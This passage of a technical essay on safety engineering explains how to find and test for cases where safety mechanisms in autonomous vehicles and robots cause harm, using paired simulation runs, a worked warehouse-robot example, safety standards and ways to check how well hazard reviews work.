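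Steps 2 and 3 depend on people's imagination, but engineers can use existing methods to make them more systematic. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a table that combines what is actually in front of a robot, the robot's estimate of what is there, and each action it could choose. The guidance also adapts a list of prompts from chemical-plant safety. Its additions include "intermittent", which would suit Uber's flickering labels, and "erroneous but credible", which would suit Cruise's mistaken side impact.

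Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives most of the assumptions behind a mechanism that asks a remote worker for help. The car has to know when to ask, the worker has to understand the scene, there has to be enough time and authority to fix the problem, and the worker's mistakes have to be rare. When the second controller is a driver in the car, reviewers can use the version of STPA for control shared between people and automation in Monkhouse (2022), *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, though she describes it as a proof of concept.

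This procedure works forward from a false assumption to possible harm. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, recommends combining forward analysis with backward analysis, which starts from an accident and looks for causes. Accident reports on similar systems are a good starting point for backward analysis. The chapter also warns that no such technique is guaranteed to find every hazard.

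Negating assumptions one at a time will miss accidents that happen only when two are false. A mechanism with 20 assumptions has 190 pairs, too many to study closely. Analysts should begin with pairs that could be false for the same reason, as with the wrong impact location and the trapped pedestrian in the Cruise crash.

### A warehouse robot that freezes

In an invented example, a warehouse robot uses a trained network to detect people and steer. When the robot detects someone within 2 metres, a hand-written rule makes it brake, lock its wheels and stay put until nobody has been that close for five seconds. With the rule off, the robot slows to a crawl and steers around people.

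The rule looks hard to fault, since a stationary robot can't run anyone over. But in their table for a mobile robot, Hawkins and colleagues mark "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction hazard. The five questions produce these candidate regimes:

| Assumption | Negation |
|---|---|
| A detected person is really there | A reflection in plastic wrapping looks like a person, with a forklift close behind |
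| The robot can stop in time | The floor is wet |
| Standing still is harmless | The robot has pinned a worker against a shelf |
| Nobody else commands the robot | The warehouse software orders it to clear the aisle |
| People can get past or will leave | Workers are evacuating through a narrow aisle |

The pinned-worker case needs a physical test because the simulator treats people as rigid cylinders. Analysts can settle the conflicting-command case by reading the code, which shows that the freeze rule always takes priority. They simulate the other regimes in 1,000 paired runs each, separating the wet-floor case from ordinary encounters. Harm means an injury in the first three rows and, in the evacuation, someone still in the aisle three minutes after the alarm.

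| Regime | Prevented | Unresolved | Induced | $D(c)$ | Times a year | Change in harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out, dry floor | 62 | 5 | 1 | −0.061 | 100 | −6.1 |
| Person steps out, wet floor | 33 | 47 | 2 | −0.031 | 5 | −0.16 |
| False detection, forklift behind | 0 | 1 | 9 | +0.009 | 40 | +0.36 |
| Evacuation, 1.8 m aisle | 3 | 4 | 310 | +0.307 | 0.02 | +0.006 |

The wet floor is a loss of protection, because coverage falls from 93 to 41 percent but the rule still prevents far more injuries than it causes. The last two regimes are inversions. Even nine induced injuries are meaningful evidence, because if the rule made no difference, nine differing pairs would all favor the same outcome only about once in 256 tests.

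The analysts then vary the evacuation. The robot is 1 metre wide and drives down the middle of the aisle, and a person needs about 0.6 metres to get past, so the inversion appears only in aisles narrower than 2.2 metres. In the replays, the robot never moves because the workers waiting for it to move are standing within 2 metres of it. With the rule off, it pulls to one side and they file past.

One possible repair is to make the robots always drive along one side, which leaves a gap of 0.8 metres. However, when the analysts rerun the ordinary encounters with this repair, injuries with the rule switched on rise from 6 to 21 per 1,000, because people stepping out from between the shelves on that side are closer to the robot when it first detects them. That adds 1.5 injuries a year. If the team counts one blocked evacuation as equivalent to 200 injuries, the repair prevents the equivalent of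 only 1.2 injuries a year.

Restricting the robots works better. The team bans them from narrow escape aisles while anyone is in the building. The longer routes cause five more encounters a year, which add about 0.03 injuries. For false detections, the team makes forklifts keep a greater distance, and induced injuries fall from nine to one in a new set of runs.

According to the review, the freeze rule should stay because it prevents about six injuries a year, but it can trap people during an evacuation in any aisle narrower than 2.2 metres. The ban removes that danger if the robots have accurate information about when the building is empty, so the team now has to test what happens when a cleaner comes in at night. A named manager accepts the remaining risk of 0.04 forklift injuries a year. The question about the pinned worker will stay unanswered until somebody tests the robot with a dummy.

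### Who does which part

Analysts need to know what the code does, so they should work closely with the developers. The analysts can write the list, negate the assumptions and run the paired tests. The red team should start without the list, because if both groups start from the same assumptions, they will probably overlook the same regimes. After its first attempt, the red team can read the list and attack the weakest entries. It needs permission to switch safety mechanisms off and a simulator that isn't built on the same assumptions as those mechanisms, and it should report to someone who isn't responsible for the release date.

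Safety-case reviewers then decide whether the evidence supports the claims. They shouldn't have designed the mechanism or run the tests, and a reviewer who proposes a repair shouldn't approve it. Whoever accepts a remaining risk should also have some independence from the project.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems may need reviewers from another organisation, while for lower-risk systems the developers' colleagues may be enough if they can take an independent view. Even an outside reviewer may examine only part of the problem. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses both outside assessors and self-assessment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance. The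 assessor could therefore miss an inversion that the team never thought of, because a safety case can be well organised and traceable without mentioning it.

### What triggers a new review

Repeating all seven steps after each retraining would be slow, and many teams would soon skip it. A better approach is to store the paired scenarios and match the response to the change:

| Change | Minimum response |
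|---|---|
| The controller is a newly trained version | Rerun every stored scenario, then search again around the worst |
| Engineers change the mechanism or add a repair | Restart at step 2 |
| The system moves to a new site or season | Recheck the assumptions and frequencies |
| The fleet grows or the support staff shrinks | Repeat the load tests |
| The mechanism acts much more or less often than expected | Find out why, and rerun the affected regimes |
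| A near miss or accident may involve the mechanism | Reconstruct it with the mechanism off |

After retraining, engineers should do a full review if induced harm has risen in any regime, even if total harm has fallen, or if coverage has dropped substantially. They should compare the new version with both the most recent version and the safest earlier one, as the driving experiment with C2 and C5 showed.

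Retraining can also fail to fix the problem that prompted it. Koopman cites a 2026 news report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that unwanted behavior is especially hard to remove from systems trained end to end, from sensors to driving commands, but says the cause is still unclear. Engineers should therefore start by retesting the regime that the new version was supposed to fix.

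Some changes happen without anybody touching the software. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a system's environment changes throughout its working life and that developers need monitoring to notice. One simple signal is how often each safety mechanism acts. If the warehouse robots start freezing twice as often, something has changed, such as the network, the plastic wrapping or the number of workers.

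### What the standards ask

Safety standards already cover hazards created by safety functions. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) addresses harm from road vehicles that are working without any fault, and it applies especially to emergency intervention systems. One of its examples is an automatic braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists hard braking among the ways an automated vehicle can directly injure its passengers.

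ISO 21448 also gives an example of how to judge an unwanted intervention. Engineers might compare an unnecessary tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers can already handle. The comparison limits how strongly the system may steer, but it doesn't show whether drivers would be safer without the system in some conditions.

SACE comes closest to the procedure above. One of its examples is a car that may be hit from behind because it stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there. SACE requires developers who change a design to remove a hazard to repeat the failure analysis, in case the change has introduced another. But it covers only whether a hazard exists and whether developers have dealt with it well enough. It doesn't compare the harm a mechanism causes in a regime with the harm it prevents there. It also leaves out the added problems of several systems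 working together, so a queue like Waymo's could fall outside it.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the learned components themselves, and a 2025 journal article updates that work. Assuring these components is necessary but can't reveal most inversions. The warehouse robot's network could detect people perfectly, and the robot would still block the aisle.

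UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, covers the whole safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause contains a requirement followed by prompts, to keep developers from missing something important. But UL sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk, so the developer still has to decide whether to accept an inversion.

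ISO/PAS 8800 is the newest of these documents for cars. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) described it during development as guidance on safety-related machine learning in road vehicles. That description is too general to show how ISO/PAS 8800 treats hazards caused by safety functions.

None of these scopes and summaries requires comparing the system with the safety mechanism on and off, and neither do SACE's activities for analysing hazards and reviewing designs. The detailed clauses of the ISO and UL standards may require this comparison. Aviation has the clearest precedent, because checking its limit on induced near-collisions requires simulating encounters with TCAS off.

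### Keeping a mechanism that harms a few

The simplest test is to keep a mechanism if it reduces total harm. By that test, keeping the warehouse's freeze rule was an easy decision even before the repairs. The rule prevented a net 5.9 injuries a year in the first three regimes, so removing it would have made sense only if a blocked evacuation counted as much as about 960 injuries.

That total depends heavily on how often a very rare event happens. The figure of one such evacuation in 50 years might come from national fire statistics. If the company had only its own record of 20 years without one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15 a year. If a blocked evacuation still counts as 200 injuries, the rule would then cause the equivalent of about 9 injuries a year in evacuations, more than it prevents elsewhere. Step 6 therefore needs a pessimistic figure, and a mechanism whose benefit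 disappears under that figure shouldn't stay unchanged just because the best guess looks good.

Totals also don't show who gets hurt. Airline passengers all share the benefit of TCAS and its small risk. A robotaxi's pull-over mostly benefits its passengers and the traffic behind it, while a pedestrian trapped underneath bears the harm. The case for accepting an inversion is weaker when the people it endangers get little of the benefit and never agreed to the risk.

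Hawkins and colleagues mention a proposal to judge automated cars by how they perform in specific scenarios instead of on average, which should help distribute risk fairly. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) adopt a related idea from Koopman and Widen, who define safety as meeting a set of constraints. Reducing total risk far enough is one constraint, and others can cover legal and ethical issues.

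However, a constraint that forbade every inversion would be too strict. It would have ruled out the early TCAS because of the Seattle encounters, and without TCAS more people would probably have died in collisions. Almost any mechanism would also fail if reviewers defined the regimes narrowly enough. A more workable constraint would limit induced harm in regimes that reviewers define before testing. If a mechanism exceeds the limit but still lowers total harm, it can stay in use while engineers look for a repair. The safety case should then record the regime, the pessimistic estimate, the rejected repairs and a date for reconsidering.

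### Why a repair can open another regime

A repair usually adds a condition, such as "reverse the advisory if the pilot isn't complying" or "skip the confirmation if staff have marked the area as blacked out". Each condition adds an assumption that can be false. Repairs can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. For example, a robot that needs stronger evidence of a person before it freezes will block aisles less often but hit people more often.

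Handing control to a human has the same drawback. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. Switching off a mechanism and alerting the driver therefore creates a new operating condition that lasts about half a minute, during which a car at 45 mph covers about 700 metres.

Restrictions tend to add fewer assumptions, but the system still has to recognise where they apply. It may do so too late, or switch modes repeatedly near the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues suggest preventing repeated switching by setting a minimum time in the out-of-bounds mode. A physical barrier across the warehouse's escape aisle would avoid these problems, as long as workers could still get through it. If two repairs remove the same inversion equally well, engineers should usually choose the one that depends on fewer new assumptions.

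## How to test whether a review finds inversions

When a review finds no inversions, either the system has none or the reviewers missed them. To tell which, engineers have to test the review. They can plant inversions for reviewers to find, give reviewers a design that later caused an accident, compare the findings of separate teams, or check the findings against what happens in service. Hospitals have tried several of these tests on their own hazard analyses, and the analyses missed many hazards.

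### Planting inversions

An engineer outside the review team *seeds* a review by changing a copy of the design so that a safety mechanism does harm in some regime. In the warehouse from the previous section, the engineer might lengthen the robots' freeze from five seconds to five minutes. Before the reviewers start work, paired runs should confirm that each planted change makes $D(c)$ positive.

If reviewers find 7 of 10 planted inversions, their detection rate is probably near 70 percent, but with such a small sample the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 to 93 percent. Finding 28 of 40 would narrow it to about 54 to 83 percent. The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many unplanted inversions exist. If the reviewers found 14 of these, and they are as easy to find as the planted ones, there are about 20 in total and about six are still missing.

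Seeded inversions may well be easier to find than real ones, because engineers plant the problems they can imagine. Popov and Strigini's objection that the artificial errors used in fault injection may not resemble real ones also applies here. Seeds copied from incidents in other companies' systems are more realistic than invented ones.

A team that suspects every regime will find every seed, so the test must also count false findings. This is easier for inversions than for hazards in general, because the team can check each suspected regime with paired runs. If the team lists 100 regimes and the runs confirm the 7 seeds and 14 others, 79 of its suspicions were wrong. That may be acceptable if checking a regime takes an hour of computer time, but not if it takes a week on a test track.

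### Designs from before an accident

In a *back-test*, reviewers get a design as it stood before a known accident. Uber's braking rules from early 2018, with the company's name removed, would be a good choice. The difficulty is hindsight, since nearly all engineers who work on automated cars have heard of the Tempe crash.

The organisers can give half the reviewers the original design and the other half a version without the braking delay. If eight out of ten reviewers of the original object to the delay, and seven out of ten reviewers of the repaired version raise the same objection, they are probably remembering the accident instead of analysing the design. The organisers should also write down in advance what counts as finding the hazard, so that a vague remark such as "the car may brake late" is not later mistaken for a prediction.

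Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared a hazard analysis with past incidents at two English hospitals. Two teams had used *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), which lists the ways each part or step can fail and what would follow, to study how staff give two antibiotics. The teams had listed the types of failure seen in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents from the previous three years. Seven of the nine incidents they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

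Gilmore and Rowbottom made a similar comparison for lung radiotherapy in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021). Their team identified 36 failure modes, which covered 25 of 38 reported incidents. Nine of the other 13 were delays or scheduling errors, which the team may not have thought of as safety problems.

The analysts in both cases worked in the organisations where the incidents had happened, so hindsight should have helped them, but they still missed 41 and 34 percent of the incidents. A back-test also covers only hazards that have already caused a recorded incident, so it can't measure how well reviewers find hazards that haven't.

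### Two teams and what both of them miss

If two teams review the same design without talking to each other, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of what both missed. Biologists call this method *capture-recapture* and use it to count animals. Suppose team A finds 12 inversions, team B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's inversions. If it finds about half of all inversions, its 10 are half of the total:

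$$\hat{N} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

Together the teams have found 16 different inversions, so about 4 remain. With such small numbers, the 95 percent interval for the total runs from the 16 already found to about 25, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The assumption most likely to fail is that team B is equally likely to find an inversion whether or not team A found it. Suppose the six inversions that both teams found are so obvious that any team would find them. Team A also found six harder ones, and team B found four different harder ones. There could easily be 50 harder ones in total, because teams picking six and four at random from 50 would have no overlap 59 percent of the time. The true total would then be 56, and the teams would have missed 40 instead of the estimated 4. The estimate can also be too high, for example if one team looks mainly at sensors and the other mainly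 at operators.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two review methods at a London service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. One team of five worked for six hours using a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. A second team of five from the same professions worked for two hours using SWIFT, a quicker method related to the prompt-based HAZOP reviews used in chemical plants, and listed 61. Only about a third of each list matched the other. The FMEA team rated 12 of its risks as most serious, and the SWIFT team had fully identified none of those 12.

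Potts and colleagues estimate that there were 190 risks in total and that the teams had found about 110 of them. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same risk. Two researchers compared the lists independently and at first agreed only moderately. The final calculation counts a partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches as full ones would lower the total to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 260.

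Both teams worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which stopped at the edge of the service. Their hazard lists largely omitted poor communication with other services, particularly family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. This supports letting a red team start without the analysts' list of assumptions.

The London teams used different methods for different lengths of time, which could explain some of the disagreement. But the two antibiotic teams both used FMEA and disagreed almost as much. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) reports that each team listed about 50 failure modes, with only 17 in common, and that they didn't agree on the five most serious. One team's risk scores added up to nearly four times the other's. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, also reports that the teams failed to reach similar conclusions.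 A second team is therefore useful even if it uses the same method as the first.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Some experimental evidence supports Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA has found more hazards than older methods. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train-door controller, anti-lock brakes and TCAS, using STPA on one system, FMEA on another and *fault tree analysis* on the third. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The groups wrote down the safety requirements they thought the software should meet.

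| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than fault tree analysis and produced nearly twice as many requirements. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but the score only compares the methods with each other. The shares in the second column add up to 100 percent, which would happen if the lists had nothing in common or if the count included shared requirements more than once. Either way, the figures don't show how many requirements all three groups missed. Only one group used each method on each system, so the experiment also can't show whether two groups using STPA would agree.

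The students had little experience of safety analysis, and professionals might do better with the methods they already know. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison, on aircraft wheel brakes, in which STPA identified hazards that the standard aviation process omitted. Leveson, who developed STPA, helped carry out that comparison, so it isn't independent evidence for the method.

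Researchers often compare hazard analysis methods with each other because it is hard to tell whether an analysis has found every cause of a hazard, and checking it against incidents over a system's lifetime takes years (*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, 2023).

None of these experiments measured how well reviews find inversions. STPA should do better than a method that looks only for broken parts, but someone still has to test that with planted inversions.

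### Flaws in safety arguments

Published tests of whether reviewers notice flaws in a safety case are hard to find. A related paper, *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), reports how far two safety experts agreed about the quality of defeaters, which are objections to a safety case. A language model generated 171 defeaters for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay, and why it mattered.

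Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest value is less alarming than it looks because the two experts gave the same score for why a cruise-control defeater mattered in 42 of 75 cases. Kappa was still low because both gave the top score so often that chance alone would produce about as many matches.

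These scores measure whether an objection is specific and reasonable, not whether the safety case has the flaw. Rohlinger and colleagues also trained a program to predict the experts' scores. Its average F1 score, which penalises misses and false alarms, was 0.84 out of 1. The program could save experts time, but it learned from objections they agreed on, so it is likely to repeat any mistake they both make.

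One defeater is that the collider relies entirely on a single system to detect beam loss. This objection is useful, but it concerns a monitor that fails to act. To find an inversion, reviewers also have to ask what harm the monitor could do when it works.

### Language models as analysts

Language models can produce these lists much faster than people. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports a test on an example from the *STPA Handbook*. A model received the first two steps of the analysis and proposed 50 unsafe control actions. Human annotators judged 39 of them correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the model's 50 loss scenarios useful.

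One proposal was that an aircraft's automatic brakes might engage during the take-off roll. A search for inversions should find hazards like this, in which a helpful function acts at the wrong time. But the handbook is public, so the worked solution may have been in the model's training data. The test also counted only the hazards the model proposed, so it doesn't show how many the model missed.

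Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that makes the model consider every command in each of STPA's four categories. With models from five vendors, the tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. They warn that such tools can cite safety standards that don't exist and write requirements too vague to test. They also report that one of their early results, a jump in the number of topics the analysis covered, disappeared when they repeated the experiment under fixed settings.

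They then had the tool analyse its own design and checked the output against 29 principles for such tools. The output covered 26 principles with a stronger pair of models and 15 with a weaker pair. The check looked for particular wording, so it shows only that the output mentioned a topic and doesn't establish whether the analysis was right.

Two 2025 papers suggest that human reviewers are still needed. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* describes language-model methods for finding defeaters as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. According to *LLMs as Judges*, earlier work had used language models to write safety cases and find defeaters but had not automated the review itself.

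*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) comes closer to addressing inversion. After adding controls to make a system safer, it repeated the last two steps of STPA on those controls to check whether they created new problems. It found language models effective at working through the checklist.

Several models could also serve as cheap extra review teams, but capture-recapture estimates from their findings would be unreliable. Models trained on similar text will probably miss many of the same inversions, which makes the estimated total too low. Their findings are also hard to match. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported complete disagreement between two models because they had used different names for the same controllers. If no findings match, the capture-recapture formula divides by zero.

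Back-tests have a similar problem, because a language model has very probably read about Tempe and Überlingen. A fair test needs unpublished designs, or old ones changed enough that the model can't answer by recalling the accident.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose engineers make 3,000 paired runs and see no induced harm. If the probability of induced harm is $p$ per run, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent runs is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

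$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = \frac{1}{1000}.$$

Induced harm is therefore unlikely to occur in more than about one run in 1,000, provided that the runs are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as real operation. If engineers took the 3,000 runs from 100 recorded trips, the runs from each trip share the same weather and perhaps a dirty camera. In the worst case, they count as only 100 independent runs, and the upper bound on the rate of induced harm rises to about 3 percent.

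The bound is also an average over all regimes. The hypothetical mechanism in the first section made harm 15 percentage points more likely in a regime that accounted for one run in 1,000. A batch of 3,000 runs would include about three visits to that regime. If the mechanism induced harm nowhere else, the batch would more likely than not contain no induced harm. Engineers would learn almost nothing about the regime from three harmless visits, because the upper bound for that regime alone would be 63 percent.

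A directed search that finds nothing in 3,000 attempts gives no such bound, because the program selects its attempts instead of drawing them from real operation. They may all have been near one harmless encounter. Lee and colleagues note that their kind of tree search converges on the best path as the number of passes increases, but this doesn't guarantee anything about the first 3,000. If the search finds nine of ten failures that engineers seeded in the simulator, an empty result is better evidence that similar failures are absent.

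### Simulator errors and hardware tests

An inversion can also be an artefact of the simulator. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s makes an emergency stop because of a false alarm, with another car 30 m behind at the same speed. If both cars brake equally hard, they collide only if the second driver takes more than 1.5 seconds to react. If a simulator gives every driver the same reaction time, raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds changes the result from no crashes to a crash after every false alarm. Analysts should therefore vary each uncertain setting across its plausible range and report whether $D(c)$ stays positive.

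The opposite error, missing a real inversion, is harder to notice, and more runs don't help if the simulator leaves out what causes the harm. A simulator that ends each run at the first collision could never show the harm from Cruise's pull-over, because the car dragged the pedestrian after the collision. A simulator that doesn't model radio interference can't show a conflict between two radars like the one Uber was worried about.

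Reviewers can look for gaps in the simulator by asking what physical effect would make each mechanism's action harmful, then checking whether the simulator includes it. They can also replay known accidents in the simulator. If it can't reproduce the harm in a well-documented case, a result showing no harm in similar situations is weak evidence of safety.

Engineers then need to confirm important findings on real equipment. They can usually do this without risking an injury, by testing the steps that lead to harm:

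1. Reproduce the conditions and record what the sensors report.
2. Check that the mechanism triggers, and measure how quickly and strongly it acts.
3. Run the complete sequence with the mechanism on and off, using a dummy or a soft obstacle.
4. Put the measured values back into the simulator and repeat the paired runs.

For the braking filter on ice, engineers could make five runs with the filter on and five with it off, in random order. If the car hits a foam obstacle every time with the filter on and never with it off, the probability of that split arising from the random order alone is 1 in 252. Engineers therefore need only a few physical runs to confirm a strong inversion once they have used a simulation to find the conditions to test.

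Confirming a small increase in risk directly would take too many physical runs, so engineers can instead measure the quantities it depends on, such as reaction times or sensor errors, and rely on the simulator for the rest. If a hardware test fails to reproduce an inversion, they should find out why before dismissing it. The simulator may have been wrong, but the test may also have left out a condition the inversion depends on, for example by using a dummy that radar detects more easily than a person.

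### Comparing predictions with later incidents

For field follow-up, reviewers first record their predictions before the system enters service. These should include how often each regime will arise, because engineers can check that long before there are enough accidents to count. The warehouse review expected 40 false detections near a forklift each year. If the robots record 40 in the first month, the real rate may be about 12 times the predicted rate, and the resulting injuries may be higher by the same factor.

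Accidents are often too rare to test whether a review finds inversions. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. They fly more than 75 million hours a year worldwide, so that is roughly one collision every eight or nine years. Near misses provide more data, but only if people report them.

*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes one way to collect the comparisons. Staff report incidents and near misses, and a safety officer trained in FMEA checks each one against the existing analysis to find failure modes the analysts missed. To find inversions, somebody also has to work out what would have happened in each incident with the safety mechanism off, because staff may report harm caused by the mechanism as an ordinary accident. Company records may also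 miss harm to outsiders, such as patients in delayed ambulances.

Repairs also distort the comparison. Suppose reviewers find 18 of 20 inversions and engineers repair all 18. Every later incident will come from the two the reviewers missed, so a score based only on incidents would be zero. A fair score must also count the repaired inversions, using the paired runs that confirmed them.

Analysts found the late-reversal weakness in TCAS by modelling, and the Überlingen collision later confirmed it. The collision could do so because airlines were still flying with the unrepaired software.
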